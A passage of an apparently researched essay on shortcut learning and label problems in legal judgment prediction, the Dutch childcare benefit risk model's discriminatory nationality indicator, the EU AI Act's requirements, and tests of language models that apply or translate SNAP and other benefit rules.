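The strength of this evidence for leakage depends on whether the 200 phrases really give away the outcome. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently reviewed 30 of the 5,000 phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories (explicit leakage, implicit leakage and none). They agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. Watson and colleagues argue that the list doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is rich in revealing phrases. That is reasonable for the removal tests, but a sample of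 30 is little evidence that the list meets even that standard.

"Unauthorised deduction from" is a doubtful entry on the list. Section 13 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* is headed "Right not to suffer unauthorised deductions", so the phrase is close to the statutory name of the claim. A worker would use it on the claim form before any decision, and a judge would use it whether the claim succeeded or failed. It probably predicts a win because claims about unpaid wages often succeed. "Sought to amend", another phrase on the list, describes a step a claimant takes before the decision.

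If many of the 200 phrases are like these, the score of 56 partly measures how well the type of claim predicts the result, which a forecast can legitimately use. Training another model on 200 ordinary phrases of similar frequency would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study has no such comparison.

Ravuru and Srivastava use a check that would suit disputed phrases. They look at cases where a cue is present but the correct label contradicts it, and measure how often the model follows the cue anyway. A researcher could do the same with wage claims that lost, and count how many the model predicts as wins. This would show how much the model relies on the phrase, though a lawyer would still have to decide whether the phrase counts as leakage.

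### Paragraph numbers in Strasbourg cases

Removing a cue can have a far larger effect. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) examined a dataset in which about 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were complaints that the Court had refused to examine, all labelled "no violation". In a full judgment, a section on procedure comes before the facts, so the factual paragraphs start at a higher number than in these documents. A model could therefore recognise many of the "no violation" cases from the paragraph numbers alone.

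The two removal experiments can be set side by side:

| Macro-F1 | Tribunal, 200 phrases | Strasbourg, paragraph numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cue left in | 62.3 | 81.2 |
| Cue removed only from the test | 60.9 | 51.2 |
| Cue removed before training | 61.6 | 82.7 |

A score of 51.2 is about what guessing between two labels would achieve. Some of that fall may be because the model had never seen texts without paragraph numbers, but a 30-point drop still shows that it depended heavily on them. The model trained without paragraph numbers did slightly better than the original.

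Santosh and colleagues found that the new model still relied on distractions of the same kind, so its recovery is not evidence that it applied the law. The refused complaints almost always opened with a stock sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation, which the dataset's extracts from full judgments lacked. When the researchers inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction flipped.

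They also compared the paragraphs that most influenced each model with those that an expert on the Court considered relevant. On the test cases, the expert had chosen 31.5% of the paragraphs that most influenced the model without numbers, against 28.2% of paragraphs picked at random. They then had the expert list misleading words, and trained a model so that its internal features would not reveal those words, the length of the text or the country involved. This raised the overlap to only 34.5%, and the macro-F1 hardly changed. The expert marked only a few dozen cases, and the method for finding influential paragraphs has the same weaknesses as other feature attributions. Still, it is striking that a model can score above 80 when the paragraphs that most influence it overlap so little with those a lawyer considers relevant.

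Watson and colleagues conclude from their last test that models can extract "genuine legal signals" once the shortcuts are removed. The Strasbourg results are a reason to be more cautious. A model retrained without 200 phrases may be using the law, the type of claim, or giveaways missing from the list. Scoring the retrained model separately on leaky and clean claims would help, because a remaining gap between the scores would suggest that some leakage is left.

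Removing giveaways can also remove facts that matter. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses two datasets in which models have to identify the legal provisions that apply to a case, and some of the case descriptions name the provision. Because people write such references in many different ways, the researchers masked every number in the text. They considered this harmless because dates and sums of money rarely matter to that task. Masking every number would, however, hide facts needed to apply an age limit or to decide whether a worker submitted a tribunal claim on time.

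### Documents from before the judgment

The more direct remedy is to use documents that existed before the decision. For the Employment Tribunal, these would be the worker's claim form and the employer's response, but researchers can rarely get them. The European Court of Human Rights publishes similar documents. When it takes up certain complaints, it sends the government concerned a summary of the facts and a list of questions, often years before the judgment.

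Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, used these summaries to predict whether the Court would find a violation. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on the facts as stated in the final decisions of the same cases. The models learned from cases decided up to 2018, and the researchers tested them on 540 cases decided in 2019:

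| Model | Facts from the final decision | Summary from before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted words and phrases | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| H-BERT (language model) | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LEGAL-BERT (language model) | 0.90 | 0.60 |

These are macro-F1 scores with two labels. The language models did much better than the simple model on text written after the decision, but no better on text written before it. Any extra patterns they detected were evidently in how the later documents were written. The tests for 2016, 2017 and 2018 gave similar results. For 2020, the scores on final decisions dropped to around 0.6 and the language models' advantage disappeared. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for a cause but could not find one.

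Part of the gap comes from the final facts containing more relevant information, rather than from leakage. The early summaries give only the applicant's side, while the final facts also draw on the government's reply and the Court's own investigation. The final facts are also slightly longer, averaging 2,000 words against 1,800, but trimming them to the same length did not lower the simple model's scores overall.

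Document layout may account for another part. Medvedeva and colleagues also counted complaints rejected as inadmissible on their merits as "no violation", and Santosh and colleagues later found that documents about inadmissible complaints open with that stock sentence. H-BERT's input was only the first eight paragraphs of facts, where such a sentence would appear. This would still be leakage, because the layout depends on the decision, but it would not come from judges slanting the facts to support their conclusions.

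Using only documents from before the judgment may not hide the outcome from a large language model, because its training data may include the judgment or commentary on it. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, asked three models to forecast events that had already happened, using only what people knew at an earlier date. They broke each model's reasoning into single statements, dated them, and estimated how much each one influenced the forecast. Between 1% and 5% of the influence came from statements that nobody could have made at the time. When the models could also search the web for pages from before the cut-off date, the share rose to between 5% and 13%, because the date filters let later material through. In the tribunal study, DeepSeek's score of 0.47 without examples gives no sign that it had memorized the outcomes.

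### Outcomes that could have been different

The labels would be a problem even with perfect inputs. The guidelines for the expert who labelled the tribunal's test claims classify settled and withdrawn claims as "Loss". A worker who accepts £10,000 from her employer and drops the case is therefore labelled as having lost. A model that learns this label well will predict a loss for strong claims that employers prefer to settle.

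Most of these disputes end in settlement or withdrawal. Acas, the public body that mediates in them, reports in *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales* that 80% of the tribunal cases that ended between January and March 2026 had no hearing. Acas settled 3,683 of them, and claimants withdrew another 1,644. Many such cases are missing from the dataset because Xie and colleagues left out single-page judgments, which often just record a withdrawal or an employer's failure to respond. This reduced 52,339 cases to 19,090.

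Leaving settled cases out causes selection bias, since the remaining disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. Steging and Zbiegień distinguish this from label indeterminacy, which arises when the settled cases stay in. Nobody knows how a tribunal would have decided a settled claim, so any label for it is a guess. Their other example is bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in custody, nobody can find out whether he would have returned for his trial, and a model trained on such files may learn to copy past detention decisions.

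Appeals also make labels uncertain. According to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), 47% of the employment appeals that reached a final hearing in 2025/26 were dismissed, so many of the others presumably changed the result. People appeal only a small and unrepresentative share of decisions, so this figure can't be used to estimate how many tribunal labels are doubtful overall. Still, it suggests that some recorded outcomes are final only because nobody appealed.

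Steging and Zbiegień tested how much the treatment of such labels matters by training models on real cases about the right to a fair trial. Seven-judge panels called Chambers had decided 5,902 of the cases, and the 17-judge Grand Chamber, the Court's highest body, had decided 191. The researchers treated the Grand Chamber's decisions as the truth. This made the labels of the Chamber cases uncertain, because the Grand Chamber might have decided those cases differently.

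They compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases, including these:

- keep the Chamber's decision as the label, as most researchers do
- leave out all Chamber cases
- copy the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case
- record a violation if at least one judge voted for one
- record no violation if at least one judge voted against one
- keep only unanimous decisions

The predictions changed a great deal even though the facts of each case stayed the same. For one Chamber case, the models' average output was 0.93 (almost certainly a violation) when a single judge's vote was enough for a violation label, and 0.02 when the models had trained on unanimous decisions. Steging and Zbiegień examined the case and found no clear reason for the difference.

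Part of the effect is mechanical, because counting one vote as enough turns some "no violation" labels into violations. The training data then contain more violations, and the model predicts them more often. The models were also weak. With the usual labels, the average Matthews correlation coefficient, on a scale where 100 is perfect, was 14 on the Chamber test cases and −5 on the Grand Chamber ones. Leaving out the Chamber cases raised the second figure to 19, but with only 34 Grand Chamber test cases and a standard deviation of 20, that is not a reliable improvement. Models this weak may give unstable answers for many reasons. The experiment shows that the choice of label can change a prediction completely, but not which choice is best, because every method rests on an assumption that nobody can check.

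Like the models that reached 0.92 for Medvedeva and colleagues, these models used facts written after the judgment, but they still predicted poorly. The two experiments cannot be compared directly because they differ in many ways, including the years tested and the rights at issue. But some collections of judgments evidently leak their outcomes more than others.

### Testing without a complete rule

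The hospital-visit claims had a formula that gave the right answer for any claimant, including ones invented for a test. Tribunal claims have no such formula, but tribunal law does contain some definite conditions. Xie and colleagues explain that someone claiming disability discrimination has to prove that she was an employee, has a disability and suffered discrimination. A researcher could change the summary of a successful claim so that the claimant has no disability, and check whether the model now predicts a loss. Watson and colleagues did not try this test, which checks a single condition and so works even when only part of the rule is known.

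For the rest of the law, a tester often could not say how an altered case should be decided. Whether an employer acted fairly may depend on details that an 80-word summary leaves out, and two lawyers could reasonably disagree even with the whole file.

Removal tests avoid this difficulty because they need only the recorded outcomes. They can show that a model relies on a phrase or a paragraph number, but not that it applies the law once that text is removed. Suppose a model learned only how often each type of claim succeeds. It would pass every test for leakage because it would use only information available before the hearing, and it might be useful to a worker deciding whether to sue. But it would give the same answer to every worker who claimed unpaid wages, including those whose employers had paid them in full.

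## Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefit risk model

The models described so far were built for research and affected no real claimants. From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model on applications for childcare benefit, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The fullest account is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens).

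The regulator began its investigation after a tip-off in April 2017. That July, the tax administration wrote that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. Almost two years later, the director of its benefits office conceded that this answer had not been entirely complete. By then the regulator's inspectors were visiting the office, questioning staff and demanding the model's records.

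### The condition on nationality or residence

Rijsbosch based his second rule on childcare benefit, which about 583,000 households receive. The main conditions for the benefit are lawful residence, work or study, and a registered childcare provider. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), families on low incomes get back up to 96% of their childcare costs, and those on high incomes get back 33.3%. The benefits office pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement afterwards and reclaims any excess.

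The condition on residence, which also applies to the applicant's partner, is roughly:

residence condition = Dutch, or (EU, EEA or Swiss national and registered with a Dutch municipality), or (other nationality and valid residence permit)

For anyone who isn't Dutch, nationality determines which other fact settles whether the condition holds, much as a claimant's sex determines the age limit in the hospital-visit benefit. Turkish nationals, for instance, can derive a right of residence from an agreement with the EU.

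### From application to manual check

The office's computer system calculated each benefit and drafted a decision. Once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments. Before that, the risk model scored the applications, and the office held back those with the highest scores for an employee to review. The model did not decide who was entitled. According to the director, it was meant to catch mistakes before any money went out, so that parents would not have to repay large sums later.

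The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, and the office kept adding new examples. The label "incorrect" was evidently broader than "not entitled", since a reviewer could approve an application in part. The model was therefore trained to recognise applications that resembled earlier incorrect ones, rather than to apply the eligibility rule.

The model used several dozen indicators, including the distance between home and childcare, the number of childcare hours and the number of children. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points to each indicator, and an application's points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, employees received the 100 applications with the highest scores. The office also said that it checked, in principle, every application above 0.8 and then added the next highest. Both statements can be true only if fewer than 100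 applications a month scored above 0.8.

The May 2018 scorecard gives 8 points for nationality code 1 and −1 for code 0, and it treats a missing or unknown nationality like code 1. The printed extract does not define the codes, but the director confirmed that not being Dutch raised the risk score. She added that this alone was never enough for a high score.

The office's scorecards showed that nationality counted towards an application's score, so anyone with access to them could find this proxy without SHAP or a specially built test set. Amnesty International calls the model a black box, which fairly describes what parents and reviewers saw, because even the employee who checked an application could not see which indicators had produced its score. The records were also incomplete. The tax administration said that it had used the nationality indicator since 2013, but it had not documented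 any training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm its use only from then until October 2018.

### Lawful residents with a higher risk score

The regulator compared the indicator with the law by going through the possible kinds of applicant:

| Applicant | Meets the residence condition | Indicator raises the risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, with or without a second nationality | yes | no |
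| EU, EEA or Swiss national, registered with a Dutch municipality | yes | yes |
| EU, EEA or Swiss national, not registered | no | yes |
| Other nationality, valid residence permit | yes | yes |
| Other nationality, no valid residence permit | no | yes |

The indicator flags everyone who fails the residence condition, because every Dutch applicant meets that condition. But it also flags every foreign applicant who lives in the country lawfully. If 98 out of 100 foreign applicants were lawful residents, it would flag all 100 and be wrong about 98.

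A single-condition test would have exposed this with three applications. The first is from a Polish mother who is registered in Rotterdam and meets all the other conditions. In the second, only her registration has lapsed. She loses her entitlement, but her risk score stays the same, because the regulator found no indicator for registration or residence permits on any scorecard. The third differs from the first only in that she is Dutch, which lowers her score without affecting her entitlement. A risk score has no correct value for an individual application, so a tester could not compute accuracy as for the hospital-visit networks, but could still require that two lawful residents whose applications differ only in nationality get the same score.

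### The tax administration's defence

The tax administration's director-general, Uijlenbroek (2019), defended the indicator in the letter *uw inlichtingenverzoek inzake Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*. He argued that the office has to process nationality because the law makes entitlement depend on Dutch nationality or a valid residence status, and that checking applications is part of awarding benefits and falls under the same legislation. He said the office could not check every award by hand, so it had to select some, and it used indicators that helped to tell applications apart.

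Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens accepted the first part of this argument, that the office could use nationality to decide whether someone was entitled, because the law requires it to. It considered the use of nationality in the risk model separately. A public body may process personal data only as far as its task makes this necessary, and the processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would do. The regulator described a less intrusive indicator that combines nationality with municipal registration or a residence permit, and this combination is the residence condition itself.

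The regulator also concluded that the indicator was discriminatory. Dutch and foreign applicants were in comparable positions, foreign applicants were more likely to be checked manually, and the office, which had the burden of proof, had not justified the difference.

Another weakness of the defence is that the office already used nationality and residence status from the population register when it calculated the benefit automatically. If that step worked, the indicator could add information about residence only where the register was wrong or out of date.

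The regulator's reasoning also has a gap, because the model predicted mistakes of every kind and the proposed alternative covers only one. If foreign applicants more often made errors about childcare hours because the form was hard to understand, the nationality indicator would pick this up and the combined indicator would not. The office could therefore have objected that the alternative served a different purpose. But that objection would have undermined the office's own defence, because errors about hours have nothing to do with the legal condition on residence. The office would have had to justify extra checks on lawful residents by pointing to mistakes that other foreigners had made.

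Uijlenbroek said that the nationality indicator lost its predictive value around the middle of 2018 because better public information and an improved application form had reduced the number of incorrect applications. A better form helps people who misunderstand the questions but does not give anyone a residence permit. Clearer information might discourage some people without a permit from applying, but his explanation still suggests that the model had learned to use nationality as a proxy for trouble with the form at least as much as for unlawful residence.

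The office removed the indicator because it had stopped predicting errors, not because anyone had compared it with the law. If it had still predicted them, routine retraining would presumably have kept it.

The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in total for this and two other uses of nationality data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The minister accepted the findings, but the government still told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not mean using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that a model that separates Dutch citizens from everyone else distinguishes by nationality, even if it ignores which foreign nationality a person has. The table supports Amnesty on this point. Amnesty also describes the practice as racial profiling, whereas the regulator found too little evidence of racial discrimination and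 based its decision on nationality alone.

### The model's share in the scandal

The childcare benefits scandal involved much more than the model. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the victims had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination.

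Much of the damage came from the repayment rules, which would have ruined people however the office had chosen applications for review. If a signature was missing from a childcare contract, or a parent had paid her own share of the costs late, the office could reclaim the entire benefit. It labelled some parents as fraudsters over such errors. If one of these parents owed more than €3,000, officials assumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and she could no longer repay in instalments. Low-income families often owed the most because they had received the most.

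Employees also searched for organised fraud by hand. In 2014, after a tip-off concerning 120 to 150 people, they retrieved the data of all 6,074 benefit applicants with Ghanaian nationality. In an internal analysis, they found no link between nationality and abuse, and considered a link with location more likely. These searches could include Dutch citizens with a second nationality, whom the risk model treated simply as Dutch. Later accounts sometimes confuse the manual searches with the model. *Algorithmic bias liability*, a guide by the Dutch law firm Law & More, says that dual nationality counted as a fraud indicator in risk selection, but the regulator found that it was never an indicator in the model.

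At the monthly quota of 100 applications, the model would have selected about 3,100 between March 2016 and October 2018, or about 6,900 if the same quota had applied since January 2013. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Unless the office selected far more applications than the quota, most of these parents must have got into trouble without being selected by the model. Investigators of organised fraud occasionally looked up risk scores to add to a tip-off, so the indicator may have influenced a few of those cases too.

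The repayment rules made selection by the model more dangerous. A check could delay a parent's payments, and if it found a small error, she could have to repay the entire benefit. If foreign and Dutch parents make small errors equally often but the office checks foreign parents twice as often, foreign parents will face ruinous demands at twice the rate. A selection model can cause this disparity even if every reviewer applies the rules correctly.

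### Learning from earlier checks

According to the minister's statement in the decision on the fine, the office had included the nationality indicator because of what it had found in earlier checks. Such findings are poor evidence if the office did not choose whom to check at random. Suppose that 5% of applications are incorrect in both groups, that the office has checked foreign applicants four times as often, and that it files every unchecked application as correct:

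| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually incorrect | 500 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Checked | 1,000 | 400 |
| Errors found | 50 | 20 |
| Recorded error rate | 0.5% | 2% |

A model trained on these records would learn to rate foreign applicants as four times as risky, although the two groups are equally risky. An ordinary test set drawn from the same records would show the same false difference. The model's selections would lead to more checks on foreigners and more recorded errors among them. Training only on checked applications would remove the effect in this example, where 5% of checked applications are incorrect in both groups. This would not help if employees had picked the most suspicious Dutch applications but checked foreign ones indiscriminately, or the other way round.

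Rotterdam trained its model for checking recipients of social assistance on data from recipients whom experts had selected for investigation, so some groups were probably overrepresented. *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts* (Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examined the model using public documents, after the city had given journalists the code. The model performed poorly and recommended people from vulnerable groups for checks more often than expected. It never officially left the pilot stage, yet it triggered 22% of the city's fraud investigations in 2019. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that several of the main hazards would have remained even if the model had been interpretable, which fits the Dutch scorecards, where nationality was clearly visible.

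A Danish model called "Model Abroad" resembles the childcare indicator more closely, although less is known about it. According to a Samaa TV report on an Amnesty International analysis, the model uses nationality in its search for recipients who claim benefits while living in another country. There, too, the office wants to know where someone lives, and nationality is a poor substitute for that.

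### What the law requires by late 2026

Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists as high-risk the AI systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It is less obvious that this covers a model that only selects applications for review, because an employee evaluates eligibility afterwards. The Act exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human assessment, but not if they profile people. The Dutch regulator classified the risk model as profiling, so an office that wanted to avoid the high-risk duties would have to argue that Annex III does not cover such a model at all.

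These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, as Law & More explains. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

Several of the duties bear on whether a model has learned the right conditions:

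- Training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must look for biases and gaps in them.
- A system must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and how the developer measured it.
- Developers must test the system against measures that they have defined in advance and that suit its purpose.
- A person whom a decision seriously affects can ask for an explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

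The right to an explanation covers only high-risk systems, so it presumably has little practical effect before the other duties start.

None of these provisions expressly requires a test of each legal condition. A developer could report the 99% accuracy of a hospital-visit network that ignores age, and the word "accuracy" would not oblige her to report its score on age alone. The duty to use representative data could even discourage the remedy that worked in those experiments, since fail-one data are deliberately unrepresentative. A supervisor could reasonably read the duties more strictly, although the text does not compel it. The supervisor could treat a shortage of applicants who fail on one condition as a gap in the data, or regard a separate score for each condition as the only suitable measure for a benefit system.

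If an explanation showed a parent that her nationality had raised her risk score, she could challenge the score. But a missing condition would be as easy to overlook in an explanation as in the readable rules, and few people complain about a benefit they have received.

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Dutch regulator held that this restriction did not cover the risk model because an employee reviewed the selected applications. Law & More adds that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and information to decide differently. The Dutch reviewers could examine an application but had no way to question why it was selected.

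The nationality indicator violated the requirement of necessity in the same law. Applying that requirement meant comparing a model's input with the wording of a legal condition, which is the closest any of these rules came to testing a single condition. However, the requirement only prevents an office from using more personal data than it needs. A model that decided claims without considering whether the parent works or studies would use less data, so it would not violate the requirement. In a scheme that pays in advance, parents whom the model wrongly approved might learn of the mistake only when the office asked for the money back.

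## Language models that are given the text of a benefit rule

The hospital-visit networks missed conditions because too few of their training cases depended on those conditions. With a large language model, an office can supply the text of the rule instead. The office can state the age limit in one sentence and doesn't need thousands of examples of claimants who fail on age alone. But a model can overlook a condition in its instructions, so someone still has to test whether it does.

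Offices can use such a model in three ways, illustrated here with one condition of SNAP, the American food benefit. A household with a gross income above a set limit is ineligible, but the limit does not apply if a member is elderly or disabled.

- The model can decide claims itself. It receives the rule and the claim and answers "eligible" or "not eligible". The office depends on it to apply the exception correctly every time.
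- It can translate the rule into software, for example "refuse if income is above the limit and nobody in the household is elderly or disabled". An ordinary program then decides the claims. If the translation leaves out the exception, the program applies the limit to every elderly or disabled household.
- It can translate the rule and a particular decision into logical formulas for a solver, a conventional program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If the rule, the household's circumstances and the answer "eligible" can't all be true, the solver reports a contradiction.

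A solver reasons reliably, but only from the formulas it receives.

### Translating the rules of seven states

From June 2024 to February 2025, a team led from Georgetown University tested how well language models could turn benefit rules into software. Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes four experiments with SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The experiments covered both programmes in five states, only SNAP in Alaska, and only Medicaid in Oklahoma. The main model, GPT-4o, is now several generations old.

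The team first asked three models about eligibility. The models did worse at listing all the criteria at once than at answering about one criterion at a time. In the second experiment, the team also gave GPT-4o the official policy documents. Its summaries were generally accurate but scored much lower for completeness. Code written from such a summary would be missing conditions.

In the third experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template with each state's rules. Without the documents, it got none of the income and asset limits right, but it got all of the citizenship and work requirements right, which vary less between states. It got the limits wrong because it lacked the facts, and supplying the documents largely solved the problem. People had written the template and chosen which conditions to include. When the team asked for the rules without a template, the results changed with the wording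 of the request.

Finally, GPT-4o wrote eligibility software. A short prompt produced incorrect results, and a detailed one produced partly correct results. When the model went through a summary and an outline before writing the code, the program didn't run. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network and Massive Data Institute Experiment with AI* (2025) concludes that models can help translate rules into code but need outside documents and human oversight when the logic is complex. The team singled out income limits as one difficulty, because a household's limit can depend on whether a member is elderly or disabled.

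### Checking the reason for a refusal

Translated rules can also be used to check decisions that somebody else has made. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, describe a system that checks the notices California's counties send to SNAP applicants and recipients. An earlier version appeared in a University of Maryland thesis of December 2025. The system tests whether the reason in a notice is consistent with the law:

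1. Software splits California's SNAP regulations into provisions and extracts a fixed vocabulary, with terms such as "gross income" and "household size".
2. OpenAI's o1, a language model from 2024, translates each provision into a formula in that vocabulary. The system stores the formula with its section number.
3. For each case, scripts take the county's reason, its decision and the facts from a published appeal decision. o1 translates the reason into the same vocabulary.
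4. A solver called Z3 works out whether the relevant provisions, the reason, the facts and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it lists a small set of provisions involved in the contradiction.

One case concerns a man living alone in San Diego County, whose benefits the county decided to stop at the end of July 2020. He worked 14 hours a week at Target for $12 an hour and received $900 in unemployment benefit every two weeks. The county converted the two-weekly amounts to monthly ones:

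wages: $336 × 2.167 = $728.11

unemployment benefit: $900 × 2.167 = $1,950.30

gross income: $728.11 + $1,950.30 = $2,678.41

The county's reason was that his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one. The appeal decision considered two limits, $1,354 and $2,082, and the system used the higher one. o1 translated the provision as

if gross income > limit for household size, then not eligible

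and translated the county's reason into the same formula. With the decision "not eligible", the solver found no contradiction. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" and left everything else alone, it found one and identified the provision on gross income.

According to the appeal decision, the gross income limit has exceptions, including one for households with an elderly or disabled member, but the printed formula leaves them out. This made no difference to the man in San Diego, because nobody in his household was disabled or over 60. If he had been 62, the county's reason would not have justified stopping his benefits, yet the solver would still have accepted it. Even a separate formula for the exception might not help, because the system in the Maryland thesis retrieves only provisions whose terms overlap with the county's reason, and this reason mentioned only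 income.

The man testified that someone had told him unemployment benefit would not count as income. Without it, his income would have been $728.11, well below both limits. A separate regulation does count the benefit as income, but the system took the total of $2,678.41 as a fact, so the solver did not check his objection.

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla tested 50 cases, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case once with the real decision and once with the opposite one. The solver gave the expected result every time except in the student cases, where it was right 90% of the time. That is 98 of 100 runs, but the paper reports 97.7%. The thesis reports the same percentage for 42 of 43 cases, and its scores for identifying the right provision also match the paper's, so some of the paper's figures may come from the older test.

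Reversing the decision is an easy test because the county's reason, once translated, already implies that the man is ineligible. "Eligible" contradicts that reason even if the formula for the law is missing or wrong. Keeping the decision and changing a legally relevant fact, such as his age, would be a harder test. Consistency with the law is also a low standard for a legal reason. If the county had stopped his benefits because he worked at Target, no formula about income would contradict that reason. To show that the law requires a refusal, a tester has to leave out the county's reason and check that the provisions and the facts alone rule out "eligible".

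The thesis also measured how often models translated three provisions correctly. o1 produced a usable formula in 7 of 90 attempts with minimal instructions and in 85 with a detailed template. But the reference formulas contain mistakes. The law requires applicants to have an income at or below the limit, while the reference formula makes everyone with such an income eligible, whatever their other circumstances. A poor applicant living in the wrong county would be eligible under the income formula and ineligible under the residency formula. A solver would report this contradiction as soon as somebody tested such a case, which is an advantage of writing rules as formulas.

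### Puzzles of adjustable difficulty

A model that decides claims itself has to apply exceptions, and exceptions to those exceptions. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests this with puzzles about witnesses. Each puzzle includes the rule that a witness should be believed unless someone testifies that the witness is lying.

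In one puzzle, Alice says that the train is late. Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's, but nobody disputes Bob's, so Alice should not be believed. GPT-4o answered that she should be believed. It followed the chain from Alice through Charlie to Dan and left Bob out of its conclusion. The puzzle gave GPT-4o every fact it needed and involved no arithmetic, so the model's mistake was misapplying the rule.

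A program generates the puzzles from a diagram of who accuses whom and computes the right answer. It can make the puzzles harder by adding witnesses or separate chains of accusations. It draws on 474 names and 90 statements, so a model is unlikely to have seen a given puzzle in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), which evaluates models on tax law, takes into account the risk that published test questions were in the training data, known as contamination.

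When all the witnesses form a single chain, the first should be believed only if the number of witnesses is odd. OpenAI's o1-preview solved all 75 single-chain puzzles it received, and sometimes used this pattern to explain its answer. The shortcut fails when there are several chains, because an odd number of witnesses can then lead to either answer.

On the puzzles with several chains, "yes" was right only 8.85% of the time, so always answering "no" would score 91%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87% and GPT-4o only 52%. GPT-4o got about 95% of the "yes" puzzles right but wrongly treated the first witness as credible in about half of the others. When the researchers shuffled the statements, which doesn't change who accuses whom, its accuracy rose to 75%. They suggest that it tended to assume that the first statement it read was true, which would mean it was using position in the text as a proxy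 for credibility.

The researchers gave o1-preview 262 puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got wrong. It made 22 mistakes, all by accepting a first witness's testimony when it should not have.

### Nested exceptions in 2026

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight of them on 225 eligibility questions, with the rules in the prompt. Their company, Aethis, makes a rule engine that competes with this use of language models.

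One set of questions used an invented law on certifying spacecraft, with exceptions nested three levels deep. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 correctly. Simpson and colleagues repeated each of the seven failed questions ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so the errors were not random. In every case it rejected an applicant who qualified. A typical fault was to find the main route to eligibility closed and not properly consider the alternatives. The hospital-visit networks made the opposite mistake of accepting too many people, because they ignored a requirement rather than an exemption.

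A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption independently reduced the wrong refusals from seven to four but caused 20 wrong approvals. By April, most of the original failures had disappeared and the error rate had dropped from 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name was the same and no change had been announced. An office that had tested the model in March would not have known that it was now using a different system, and the next unannounced change could make the system worse.

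Aethis's engine agreed with the formal rules on all 225 questions, as expected of software that executes a written specification exactly. This agreement is little evidence that the specification matches the law. A better test used 949 cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks by other researchers. On those cases, the engine was significantly more accurate than each of three leading language models.

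### Advice on food benefits in October 2026

Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) provides the newest measurements on SNAP. It tests models on 459 questions of the kind that applicants and recipients ask. In the version of 12 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 74.9%. The best score in June was 68.1%. The models can search the web but aren't given the text of the rules. Each answer is graded against a list of expected points that SNAP experts have validated, so the score doesn't measure how often a model would judge a household's eligibility correctly.

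In the June study, Vals AI tested models with and without web search and the ability to ask the person follow-up questions. The models averaged 28.2% with neither, 32.7% with search alone, 52.7% with follow-up questions alone, and 58.4% with both. Many of the errors therefore came from missing facts about the person's situation, and the models could not have avoided these errors by applying the rules better.

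Vals AI also found that models struggled with the procedures of local offices, with recent changes in the law, and with questions that combined several rules. The errors in these studies can be sorted by what went wrong:

| Error | Cause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o gives the wrong income limits when it has no documents | Missing fact about the rule |
| A model doesn't know how a local office reschedules interviews | Missing fact about the procedure |
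| A model gives advice without asking about the household | Missing fact about the claimant |
| GPT-4o leaves Bob's testimony out of its conclusion | Misapplied rule |
| Claude Opus 4.6 rejects someone who qualifies through an exemption | Misapplied condition |
| A model goes wrong when household members, deductions and state limits interact | Misapplied condition, arithmetic or both |

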